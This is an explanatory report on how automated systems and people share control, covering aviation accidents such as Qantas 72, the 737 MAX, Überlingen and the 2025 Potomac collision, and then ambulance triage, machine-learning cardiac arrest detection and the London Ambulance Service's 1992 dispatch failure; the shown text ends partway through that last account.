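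European regulators made airlines replace that model of probe. Regulators in several countries later required more training in stall recovery and in flying by hand at high altitude. The training came too late for the crew of an AirAsia A320 that stalled and crashed in December 2014 after its autopilot disconnected, killing 162 people.

The BEA also studied more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar Airbus aircraft had lost their speed readings in cruise, and found that those crews kept control. Crews therefore usually survived this kind of handover, but the outcome depended on what the surprised pilots did in the first minute.

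### Qantas 72: a false measurement that passed the checks

The computers on Air France 447 stopped protecting the aircraft because they had detected bad data, but those on Qantas flight 72, another A330, failed to detect it. The Qantas aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began to send brief, false spikes. Some spikes gave the angle between the wing and the airflow as more than 50 degrees, when it was really about two.

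When one measurement spiked away from the others, the flight control computers were programmed to ignore it and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in its 2011 report that a second spike could get through if it arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. This happened twice, and each time the computers calculated that the aircraft was about to stall and pushed the nose down.

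About two minutes before the aircraft dived, the autopilot disconnected and the cockpit began displaying contradictory alerts for a stall and for excessive speed. None of the alerts indicated that a dive was coming. The captain pulled back on the sidestick when the dive began, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The nose dropped to more than eight degrees below the horizon, throwing people and loose objects against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The pilots regained control within seconds and landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield.

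Airbus rewrote the rule for handling spikes and gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. The Australian investigators knew of no other case in which the flaw had pushed an aircraft's nose down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. They never found what triggered the false data.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and an assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS (the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated automatically while the pilots were flying by hand. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the airflow, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

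Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators later found that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. The false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the electric trim switch on his control column, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

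MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second and reached its limit of 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. A pilot could stop the movement with the trim switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. Boeing had judged that such a delay could be catastrophic.

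The assumption was especially weak because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A crew would have to recognise that unfamiliar signs pointed to a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew about. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column and made the two pilots' speed and height displays show different values. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, because a software error had tied it to an optional display.

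After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to cut off power to the stabiliser. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, one sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again. American investigators blamed the crew's handling of speed and thrust more than Ethiopian investigators did.

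Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than a few degrees. It acts only once for each genuine event, and never so strongly that the pilot can't overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. Engineers could have made all these changes to MCAS before the first crash, since the aircraft already carried the second sensor.

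### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

A more recent event on a JetBlue A320 probably began in a computer. On 30 October 2025, the aircraft's nose suddenly dropped without a command from the pilots during a flight from Cancún to Newark. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost only a little height. The crew had no warning, and the descent ended before they could have diagnosed the cause. They diverted to Tampa, where ambulances took at least 15 people to hospital.

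On 28 November Airbus announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data" that the flight controls need. High-energy particles can flip a bit (a stored 0 or 1) in a computer's memory, and designers normally include checks to catch such errors. The suspect computer controls the elevators and ailerons and was running a recent version of its software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency called a malfunction of this computer a "possible contributing factor" and warned that in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overstress the aircraft. Neither statement came from a completed accident investigation, so the solar explanation is only the manufacturer's best account.

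Although the event had killed nobody, about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, needed work before they could carry passengers again. Most only had to go back to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work. One update had exposed thousands of aircraft to the same suspected fault, which a single correction then removed from nearly all of them within days.

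The event does not appear in Boeing's list of 36 jet accidents in 2025, perhaps because the injuries were not serious enough. The list does include a January accident in which a United Airlines 787 gained and lost height after its autopilot disconnected, seriously injuring one person. Accident statistics can leave out an automation failure that affects thousands of aircraft if, by luck, nobody is seriously hurt.

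### Überlingen: a controller and a computer disagree

A collision avoidance system can give the right instruction and still fail to prevent a collision if a person gives a different one. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 carrying schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, TCAS II. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone line and part of his warning system.

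The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, according to the German investigators' 2004 report, TCAS gave the Tupolev an order to climb and the 757 an order to descend. The 757's crew descended as ordered. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the order to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

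The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed, and his own instruction was not fed into TCAS. The Tupolev's crew knew about both instructions and had about half a minute, at night, to choose between them. One passage in their manuals described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, while another warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to its instructions. The investigators listed this contradictory guidance among the causes, along with the staffing in Zurich and the crew's decision to follow the controller.

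In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that a pilot must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft conflicting instructions. Later TCAS software can detect that one aircraft is moving the wrong way and reverse the order to the other. Conflicting orders from a controller and TCAS had already led to a near-collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, when one crew followed the controller's mistaken instruction.

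Always obeying the system carries a small risk of injury. Boeing's list for 2025 includes two flights, one by Norwegian Air Sweden and one by Delta, on which a pilot's response to a resolution advisory seriously injured someone. The risk is almost certainly worth accepting, because an advisory protects both aircraft only if each crew can rely on the other to follow theirs.

### Germanwings 9525: a valid command from a malicious pilot

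On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit while the A320 was at 38,000 feet over France. The co-pilot locked the door and turned the autopilot's altitude setting down to 100 feet. The automation had no fault and received no bad data, and the autopilot flew the descent smoothly towards the Alps for about ten minutes. The terrain warning sounded, but only the co-pilot could respond. All 150 people on board died.

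Envelope protection did not intervene because the aircraft never approached a stall or an excessive speed before it hit the mountain. The captain tried to break down the cockpit door, but airlines had strengthened these doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep people out.

The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had planned the crash and had hidden a mental illness from his employer. The reforms dealt mainly with people. European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, then relaxed this the following year. Later rules required psychological assessment before an airline hires a pilot and gave pilots access to support programmes. Pilots can still set an autopilot to a dangerous altitude. A system that rejected such a setting might have saved the flight, but it would need a reliable way to tell a deliberate crash from an emergency or an error in its own map.

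Airbus excludes suicide from its accident rates, and Boeing excludes hostile acts. This makes sense for finding technical and operational hazards, but it means that a low accident rate doesn't show how easily somebody could misuse the system.

### Washington, 2025: too low for an order

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's announcement *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

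According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet's TCAS detected the helicopter and announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the impact, when the jet was 448 feet above the ground. The two aircraft were about one nautical mile apart and closing at 200 knots. At a greater height, TCAS could have followed this alert with an order to climb or descend, but it suppresses such orders when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground.

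The jet's pilots had learned not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They were flying a demanding night approach, and the announcement did not indicate where to look. They saw the helicopter only about a second before the collision. Their airline had trained them to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instructions, so the NTSB thought they would probably have followed one.

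The controller's software also detected the danger and showed a conflict alert on his screen 26 seconds before the collision. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the crucial words of that instruction. The instructor on board said he had the aircraft in sight, but he had probably not identified the right one among the lights. The helicopter pilots also carried tablets that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the impact, but the tablets did not connect to their helmets, so they would not have heard the alert over the noise.

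Engineers set the 900-foot limit to prevent nuisance orders, because aircraft waiting on the runway could trigger orders in those coming in to land. Modern transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of this problem, but nobody had lowered the limit. Replacing TCAS with its successor, ACAS Xa, would not have been enough, because it uses the same limit, though it would have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds sooner. When the investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa giving orders down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%.

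That result covers one encounter and assumes the crew follows the order. A lower limit might also produce more unnecessary orders when a sudden climb or descent is especially risky. The investigators therefore recommended that the FAA study whether it could lower the limit safely, and require the change if so. They also recommended fitting ACAS X to new and existing airliners.

The investigators put more weight on the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a landing path, and on air traffic control's habit of relying on pilots to see and avoid each other, than on the alerting systems. The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts in March 2025. TCAS's 900-foot limit was documented, and the airspace around the airport routinely brought aircraft close together below that height.

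### What the accidents have in common

In most of these accidents, the software did what its designers had told it to do, but they had not foreseen a particular situation, such as two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart or a pilot who needed ten seconds instead of four. People wrote these rules and could inspect them, but inspection didn't reveal the gaps before the accidents. Inspection helped more afterwards, because engineers could often find the rule responsible and change it on every aircraft.

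Spare sensors helped less than one would expect from their number. Ice affected all three pitot probes on the A330 over the Atlantic. The Qantas aircraft acted on data from a faulty air data unit even though its other two units were working. Deliberate interference makes it more likely that several sensors will be wrong at once. IATA says reports of false satellite navigation signals that mislead aircraft nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

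The accidents don't support a general rule that machines should have more authority, or less. MCAS had too much for a program that relied on one sensor. At Überlingen and Washington, a system that could fly the escape manoeuvre itself might have saved everyone, provided it was also allowed to act near the ground. Crews repeatedly had very little time. In several cases they had to understand the failure within seconds, using displays that did not show what had failed, so their power to overrule the computer was of little use.

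Accidents are a biased sample, because when automation prevents a crash, the flight usually lands on time and nobody writes a report. Around Washington National, ground receivers recorded about 15 resolution advisories (collision-avoidance instructions to pilots) a month in the two years from April 2023, or about 360 in all, and almost none became news.

These 360 orders can't all be counted as rescues, because TCAS often gives orders when the pilots can already see each other and are keeping apart. The count doesn't show how many orders prevented a collision. One in a hundred would mean nearly two rescues a year near a single airport, while one in ten thousand would probably mean none in the whole two years.

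Accident records also leave out successful human interventions. The Lion Air aircraft that crashed had the same MCAS fault on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew, who cut power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. The crew did not fully explain the problem in their report, and the airline flew the aircraft again the next morning. If the fault had occurred only on that earlier flight, few people would have heard of MCAS.

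Accident rates partly avoid this bias because they divide by all flights, including those on which a pilot or a computer prevented an accident. But they measure how well the two work together and don't show how either would perform alone. Some of the missing evidence exists. The receivers around Washington were already recording resolution advisories before the collision, and radar data showed helicopters and airliners passing within 500 feet of each other more than five times a month. The NTSB found that the FAA had not been using either record to look for the danger.

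## How does software decide who gets an ambulance first?

Flight software usually deals with one aircraft, or two about to collide, but ambulance software has to rank people who all want help at the same time. A mistake on one call can therefore harm somebody else waiting for the same vehicle. A call handler first follows a script that sets the call's priority, and a dispatcher then uses computer-aided dispatch to match waiting calls with vehicles.

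### The first minute of a call

Suppose a woman in England rings 999 because her husband has collapsed and is gasping. A telephone operator connects her to the ambulance service, where the call handler immediately asks whether he is conscious and breathing. *Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017), a University of Sheffield evaluation, describes three such questions, asked before the main script. If the patient isn't breathing, or is unconscious with noisy breathing, the call gets the highest priority at once. The dispatcher sends help while the call handler keeps talking to the caller.

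The words "noisy breathing" matter because people in cardiac arrest often gasp for a few minutes, and their relatives may reasonably say they are breathing. A rule that accepted a plain "yes" would miss them. Even the simplest rule in the system still depends on the call handler to judge, from a frightened caller's description or a sound in the background, whether the breathing is normal.

The call handler also checks the caller's account of the main problem against a list of serious conditions and events, a step called "Nature of Call". In most of the services that Turner and colleagues studied, these quick checks identified about 75% of the most urgent calls and cardiac arrests before the main script began. The other quarter had to wait until the call handler went through the script.

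### Two scripts

Now suppose the second caller has had stomach pain since the morning. This patient is awake and breathing normally, so the call handler moves on to the full script. Each English ambulance service uses one of two systems for this script.

The Medical Priority Dispatch System began as a set of cards that Jeff Clawson, a doctor in Salt Lake City, wrote in the late 1970s. Services in many countries now use it as software. The call handler asks what happened and picks one of about three dozen protocols, such as abdominal pain, falls or breathing problems. Each protocol has its own questions, and the answers determine a code. In the code 9-E-1, for example, 9 is the protocol for cardiac arrest, E is the most urgent level and 1 identifies the finding. The questions for abdominal pain include age, alertness and fainting. A man of 65 who has nearly fainted gets a more urgent code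 than a man of 20 who hasn't, because the older man is more likely to have a burst artery.

NHS Pathways, which NHS England runs, first asks about symptoms of conditions that could kill within minutes. Each reassuring answer leads to questions about something less urgent. The script ends with a "disposition", which is the kind of help the patient needs and how soon, such as an ambulance, a visit to a family doctor or advice on coping at home. The NHS 111 telephone line for less urgent problems uses the same system, so somebody who rings 111 about chest pain can get an ambulance without dialling 999.

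Both systems follow fixed rules, which only help if the call handler starts with the right protocol. A caller may say that her husband is having a fit, which can be the first visible sign of a cardiac arrest. If the call handler chooses the protocol for seizures and doesn't check his breathing again, they may go on to ask all the right questions about a seizure while he is in cardiac arrest.

The choice of triage system also seems to affect what priority patients get. Turner and colleagues followed three ambulance services that were trying out new priority categories. Across the services, the top category accounted for 6% to 11% of calls and the second for 42% to 56%. The researchers thought these differences most likely arose because the services used two different triage systems. Differences between the patients may explain some of the gap, but two people with the same symptoms could probably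 get different priorities if they were on opposite sides of a county boundary.

### What staff can change

Most call handlers in England are not nurses or paramedics. They have to follow the script closely and generally can't lower a call's priority because the caller sounds calm. If something worries them, they can pass the call to a clinician in the control room. Clinicians can ring a patient back, raise or lower the category, or decide that the patient doesn't need an ambulance.

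Ambulance services often decide not to send anybody. According to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026), they closed 19.8% of incidents (about 164,000) by telephone in July 2026 without sending a vehicle. That was the second-highest share on record.

Dispatchers control the ambulances. They can reject the one the software proposes, or redirect one already heading to a less urgent patient. They don't normally change a patient's medical priority themselves.

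These rules make it easier to raise a priority than to lower one. This is sensible for the patient on the telephone, because a slow response may be fatal and an unnecessarily fast one does them little harm. But a wrongly raised priority makes other patients wait behind one more call.

### Four categories and the time each patient waits

England sorts the results of both scripts into four categories. Category 1 is for immediate threats to life, such as cardiac arrest. Category 2 covers other emergencies, including suspected strokes and heart attacks. Category 3 is for urgent problems and Category 4 for less urgent ones. The response time standards use the average and the 90th centile, the time within which nine out of ten patients get a response. The table compares these standards with NHS England's figures for July 2026.

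| Category | Standard | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average 7 min; 90th centile 15 min | Average 8 min 0 s; 90th centile 14 min 23 s |
| 2 | Average 18 min; 90th centile 40 min | Average 29 min 49 s; 90th centile 1 h 1 min |
| 3 | 90th centile 2 h | 90th centile 4 h 20 min |
| 4 | 90th centile 3 h | 90th centile 5 h 37 min |

Services met only one of these six standards. They have met the 15-minute standard for Category 1 every month since December 2024, but have missed the seven-minute average since April 2021. For Category 2, the NHS has temporarily relaxed the 18-minute target to 30 minutes, according to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts. July's average was 11 seconds under the relaxed target.

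July was a bad month, but the year was better overall. NHS England reported in May that average response times in Categories 2 and 3 in April were the shortest for five years. But demand keeps rising, and ambulance crews dealt with almost 870,000 incidents in October 2026, their busiest month on record, according to NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026).

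The categories are also very uneven in size. The February 2026 counts from NHS Providers put about 10% of incidents in Category 1 and 50% in Category 2, or roughly 13,300 Category 2 incidents a day. Being in Category 2 therefore does little to determine which of those patients gets an ambulance first. Their order depends on how long each has waited, which vehicles are free, and whether a clinician has looked at the call. A person with a stroke may be competing mainly with other Category 2 patients, and the script doesn't further rank them by how sick they are.

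### Taking longer to ask questions

Until 2017, English ambulance services had to aim for an eight-minute response to almost half of their calls. About 3% of calls were "Red 1", the most urgent, and another 40–45% were "Red 2". For everything except Red 1, the official clock started no later than 60 seconds after somebody answered the call, even if nobody yet knew what was wrong.

This gave services a strong reason to send something quickly. As a result, according to a presentation on the programme by Turner (2017), services dispatched vehicles before they knew the problem, sent several to the same patient, and used fast cars to "stop the clock" while the patient still waited for an ambulance that could carry them. They also repeatedly stood vehicles down halfway through a journey. The triage software may have worked well, but because of the target its answer came too late to be useful.

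The Ambulance Response Programme gave call handlers more time to assess calls. Services in the trial could spend up to 180 seconds on a call before the response-time clock started, and one later tested 240 and 300 seconds. The programme added the quick questions about breathing and consciousness so that patients in cardiac arrest would not have to wait for the longer assessment.

Turner and colleagues compared services that made the change with four that had not yet, using weekly data from October 2014 to spring 2016. They adjusted for the season, call numbers and the hours that crews lost waiting at hospitals. Of 30 measures, 23 improved and five showed no significant change. The measures that got worse concerned lower-priority calls. The share of Red 2 calls reached within eight minutes rose by 6.6%. The researchers settled on 240 seconds as the best limit.

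The largest gain was in ambulance availability. The researchers estimated that the extra questioning time could free 10,243 ambulance responses a week across England, because services sent fewer duplicate vehicles and cancelled fewer journeys. A later phase, which replaced the red and green priorities with new categories, added the equivalent of another 4,500 a week. Together they come to about 767,000 a year, close to the "up to 750,000" reported in Medical Xpress' *Study shows new ambulance service standards could lead to a better response* (2017). The longer questioning accounts for about 70% of that total.

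There is good evidence that the longer assessment used vehicles better, since the comparison services faced the same winter and the same rise in demand. The evidence on safety is weaker. Services reported no serious harm from the change, but weekly incident reports can easily miss a patient who would have lived if help had come two minutes earlier. England adopted the new categories nationally even though they had no comparison group and the researchers said they could tell only that the categories were different from the old ones, not whether they were better or worse.

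Turner and colleagues' review of earlier research found a clear benefit from faster ambulance responses only for cardiac arrest. A British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies found no difference in deaths when the response took longer than eight minutes, and an American study found a benefit only when it took less than four. These studies adjusted for how ill the patients were, but probably not perfectly, and crews may drive fastest to the people most likely to die, which could hide a benefit from speed. Still, if a few minutes matter mainly in cardiac arrest, identifying cardiac arrests is the triage system's most important task.

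### The price of catching more cardiac arrests

People and machines that screen emergency calls for cardiac arrest both miss some real arrests and flag some calls that aren't arrests. Sensitivity is the share of real arrests they find, and specificity is the share of other calls they correctly leave unflagged.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 calls, 100 of which are cardiac arrests, and uses a detector with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity. It finds 85 arrests and misses 15. It also raises false alarms on 297 (3%) of the other 9,900 calls. Although both percentages are high, only 85 of its 382 alerts, or about 22%, are real, because there are 99 other calls for every arrest.

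Suppose the service lowers the threshold for an alert, so that sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 90%. The detector finds ten more arrests, but false alarms rise from 297 to 990, which is about 69 more for each additional arrest found.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after an alert. If the alert only reminds the call handler to ask again about breathing, 69 false alarms add perhaps half an hour of questions in total. If every alert sends two vehicles with sirens on, the service may have none left for the next real cardiac arrest.

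### The Copenhagen trial

A randomised trial in Copenhagen tested a machine-learning detector on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019 (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. Once a second, the software estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it, at random.

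Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. The researchers later used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to confirm which calls had been arrests, which left 654 calls for the main comparison.

Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) for those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers began giving instructions for chest compressions in 65% of calls with alerts and 62% of those without, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

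Yet across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the group that saw alerts, the alert came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. The software still helped less than these figures would suggest.

One reason is that the trial included only arrests the software had already flagged, which were probably the more obvious ones, since dispatchers recognised nine out of ten without help. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have improved by only about ten percentage points, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of that size. Based on their counts, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts could still be useful, though the trial rules out a very large benefit.

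The dispatchers also had reason to distrust the alerts. The software's specificity was 97.4%, compared with 99.6% for the dispatchers, and fewer than one in five alerts was for a real cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who had just seen several false alarms might well wait to hear more before sending a doctor. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and raised the possibility of more training, but training dispatchers to obey every alert would also make them obey the false ones.

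The researchers calculated that if dispatchers had always followed the software, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised, which might be worthwhile in a city with spare ambulances but not in a service where Category 2 patients already wait half an hour. Most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die even when the dispatcher recognises the arrest, so recognising 54 more arrests would have saved far fewer than 54 lives.

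The software was also out of action so often that it processed only about three-quarters of the calls during the trial. Dispatchers handled the rest in the usual way, which a service could not do if it had replaced them with the software.

### What newer AI has added

The trial is now several years old, but dispatchers still miss up to 25% of cardiac arrests in the first emergency call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025), a review. It describes AI-assisted dispatch as one of several tools, alongside drones that carry defibrillators and apps that alert nearby volunteers. Much of its evidence for machine learning comes from recordings of old calls, including 108,607 from Copenhagen. Studies of recordings show how well software can classify a call, but in Copenhagen good classification didn't change what dispatchers did.

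*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses the Copenhagen detector as an example of a system without explanations. One neural network turned the call into text and a classifier then made a prediction, but the dispatcher saw only the alert. A very short explanation, such as the caller's words about breathing, might help dispatchers trust the alert. A longer one could take more time to read than asking the caller to put a hand on the patient's chest and say whether it is moving.

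Other researchers have tried to predict the urgency of all calls, not just cardiac arrests. That requires a record of which past patients were really urgent, and no such record is entirely satisfactory. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* (2023), a proof of concept from Singapore, criticises a London study for using transport to hospital as its measure. An ambulance crew may take a frail person to hospital because nobody is at home to look after them, and may not take someone who was seriously ill an hour earlier but has recovered. A model trained on those decisions would learn to predict transport rather than urgency, and would reproduce any habits the crews had.

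Automated call-taking has started with less urgent calls. Some American emergency centres use AI voice agents on their non-emergency lines, where people report noise or ask about a towed car. The agents transfer callers who seem to have an emergency. No published trial appears to have tested such an agent handling real emergency medical calls alone.

The non-emergency line is a sensible place to start because a false alarm only means transferring the caller to a person. But a few callers do have emergencies. If there are ten in 10,000 calls, an agent with 85% sensitivity would miss one or two, and those callers might spend several minutes talking to a machine before anyone noticed. A low complaint rate wouldn't show that this had never happened.

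### Why the nearest ambulance may be the wrong one

Once a call has a priority, a dispatcher or a program has to choose a vehicle, and the usual rule is to send the nearest one that is free. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* (2026), a review of research on ambulance planning, calls this approach intuitive and widespread. It is easy to explain to a patient's family and gives the present caller the shortest wait, but it doesn't take the next caller into account.

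Suppose two ambulances, A and B, are free. A is 5 minutes from the first patient and B is 7 minutes away. The next call will come before the ambulance sent to that patient is free again. It has a 70% chance of coming from a busy district, which A can reach in 3 minutes and B in 14. Otherwise it will come from a quiet district, which A can reach in 14 minutes and B in 4.

If the dispatcher sends A, B has to take the next call, and the expected total wait is:

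5 + (0.7 × 14) + (0.3 × 4) = 16.0 minutes

If the dispatcher sends B, the total is:

7 + (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 14) = 13.3 minutes

Sending the more distant ambulance saves 2.7 minutes on average, but the first patient waits two minutes longer for the benefit of somebody who hasn't called yet. It shortens the expected total wait whenever the chance of a call from the busy district is above about 57%. But if the first patient is in cardiac arrest, adding up minutes is the wrong way to compare the options, because two more minutes without a defibrillator matter much more to that patient than 11 minutes do to somebody with a broken wrist.

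*An Analytical Approach for Dispatch Operations of Emergency Medical Services* summarises a 2017 study in which Jagtenberg and colleagues simulated a realistic Dutch ambulance service. Under the nearest-ambulance rule, the proportion of late arrivals was about 2.7 times as high as under the best possible policy. That policy relied on knowing about every call in advance, which is impossible for a real dispatcher, so a practical rule would achieve only part of the improvement.

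Minimising the number of late arrivals also has a flaw. If the limit is 15 minutes, a patient who waits 16 counts the same as one who waits 40, so once a patient has waited past the limit, reaching them sooner does not improve the program's score. Choosing the objective is a moral decision, much like choosing a threshold for alerts, and a dispatcher who sees the proposed vehicle on a screen may not know which objective produced it.

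Better policies seem to break the nearest-ambulance rule mainly for patients who can safely wait. *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors* (2019) describes a simulation in which an optimised policy still sent the nearest suitable ambulance to almost every patient classified as high-risk. Distance mattered less for patients classified as low-risk. This is a reasonable compromise, but it makes triage errors more dangerous. If the script wrongly gives somebody with a burst artery low priority, that patient may wait longer in the queue and then get an ambulance from further away.

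The dispatcher can protect the next patient without delaying the first by sending A and moving B towards the busy district. If B gets there in time to cover the district as well as A did from its original position, the expected total wait falls to 11.3 minutes, less than with either of the other choices. *Dynamic ambulance relocation* (2023), a review of this practice, describes an operator at the dispatch centre directing ambulances to temporary locations. The disadvantage is that crews may spend much of a shift driving between places where there is no emergency yet.

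### How often does software send the vehicle itself?

There seems to be no published count of how often software assigns an ambulance without a dispatcher's approval. The research usually treats the software as an aid to the dispatcher. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, for example, says that real-time systems may help the dispatcher decide which unit to assign. Dispatch programs can also be set up to assign a vehicle automatically, typically for the most urgent calls, where the few seconds a human check takes might matter. London tried to automate most of the decision in 1992, with disastrous results.

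Whether a computer or a dispatcher decides who gets an ambulance therefore varies between ambulance services. In some places it may also vary between calls to the same control room, such as one for a cardiac arrest and one for a sprained ankle.

Software has more freedom to alert volunteers. In many areas, a call coded as a cardiac arrest triggers an automatic message to trained people nearby, asking them to start chest compressions or fetch a defibrillator. *Learning to dispatch volunteers to out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* (2026) used simulations of Auckland to find better rules for whom to alert and when. In its mathematical model, the best policy stops sending alerts once a volunteer has accepted. Until then, it decides whether to alert another based on how far away the closest remaining volunteers are. Computing the best policy for each arrest would take too long, so the researchers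 trained a classification tree to choose among rules prepared in advance.

Giving software this authority is easier to defend than letting it assign ambulances. An unnecessary message may disturb a volunteer and make them less likely to respond next time, but it doesn't take an ambulance away from another patient.

Ambulance services probably have the missing evidence in their own records. Dispatch systems normally log when a call arrives and when a vehicle is assigned, and many could also record which vehicle the software proposed. Dispatchers who change one proposal in five are probably exercising real judgement, but a rate of one in a thousand could mean either that the software is excellent or that dispatchers are too busy to check its proposals.

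## What happens when ambulance dispatch software fails?

Dispatch software can crash, or it can keep running and send the wrong ambulances. Both happened to the London Ambulance Service in 1992. On 26 October, the software kept running but lost track of the vehicles. In the early hours of 4 November, it crashed, which caused much less disruption.

### A system that needed perfect information

Until 1992, London's ambulance control room used paper forms to dispatch ambulances. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how call takers wrote each call on a form, which a conveyor belt carried to a colleague who checked for duplicates. An allocator for the part of London where help was needed then chose an ambulance, using notes of where each vehicle was. This was all supposed to take no more than three minutes.

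In theory, the new system could send an ambulance in under a minute. It tracked the vehicles automatically, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal to report each stage of a job. The software proposed the nearest available ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance without involving an allocator. A person still had to accept each proposal, but the inquiry team noted that the design depended on staff trusting the computer, because it would work worse if they regularly second-guessed it.

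The service had already abandoned one dispatch system with a budget of about £7.5 million. For its replacement, managers set a deadline of 8 January 1992 and told suppliers it was not negotiable. They signed the main contract only in August 1991, although consultants had suggested allowing 19 months even for a ready-made package. The winning bid of £937,463 was about £700,000 below the next one and included £35,000 for developing the dispatch software. A small company that had never built such a system developed that software. The inquiry team thought no software company could have met the deadline.

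When the deadline passed, the service began using the system in parts. Call takers entered calls on the computer and printed them out, and allocators still chose the ambulances. There were many faults, including software that failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, lost radio messages, and crews taking a different ambulance from the one they had logged on to. But each allocator worked with a radio operator and had paper records, so the two could correct a vehicle's status or overrule a bad proposal.

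### The failure of 26 October

At 7 a.m. on 26 October the service removed most of these protections at once. It stopped using paper records, rearranged the control room and separated the allocators from the radio operators. It also merged three regional operations into one for all of London. Staff could use only the ambulances that the computer proposed, and managers told them to keep radio conversations to a minimum.

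By then the service had logged 1,513 problems with the system, and 81 were still open. It judged that two of these could severely degrade the service, 44 could harm the quality of service to patients, and 35 were minor. One of the two severe problems was that the computer misread status messages from ambulances, which were among its most important data.

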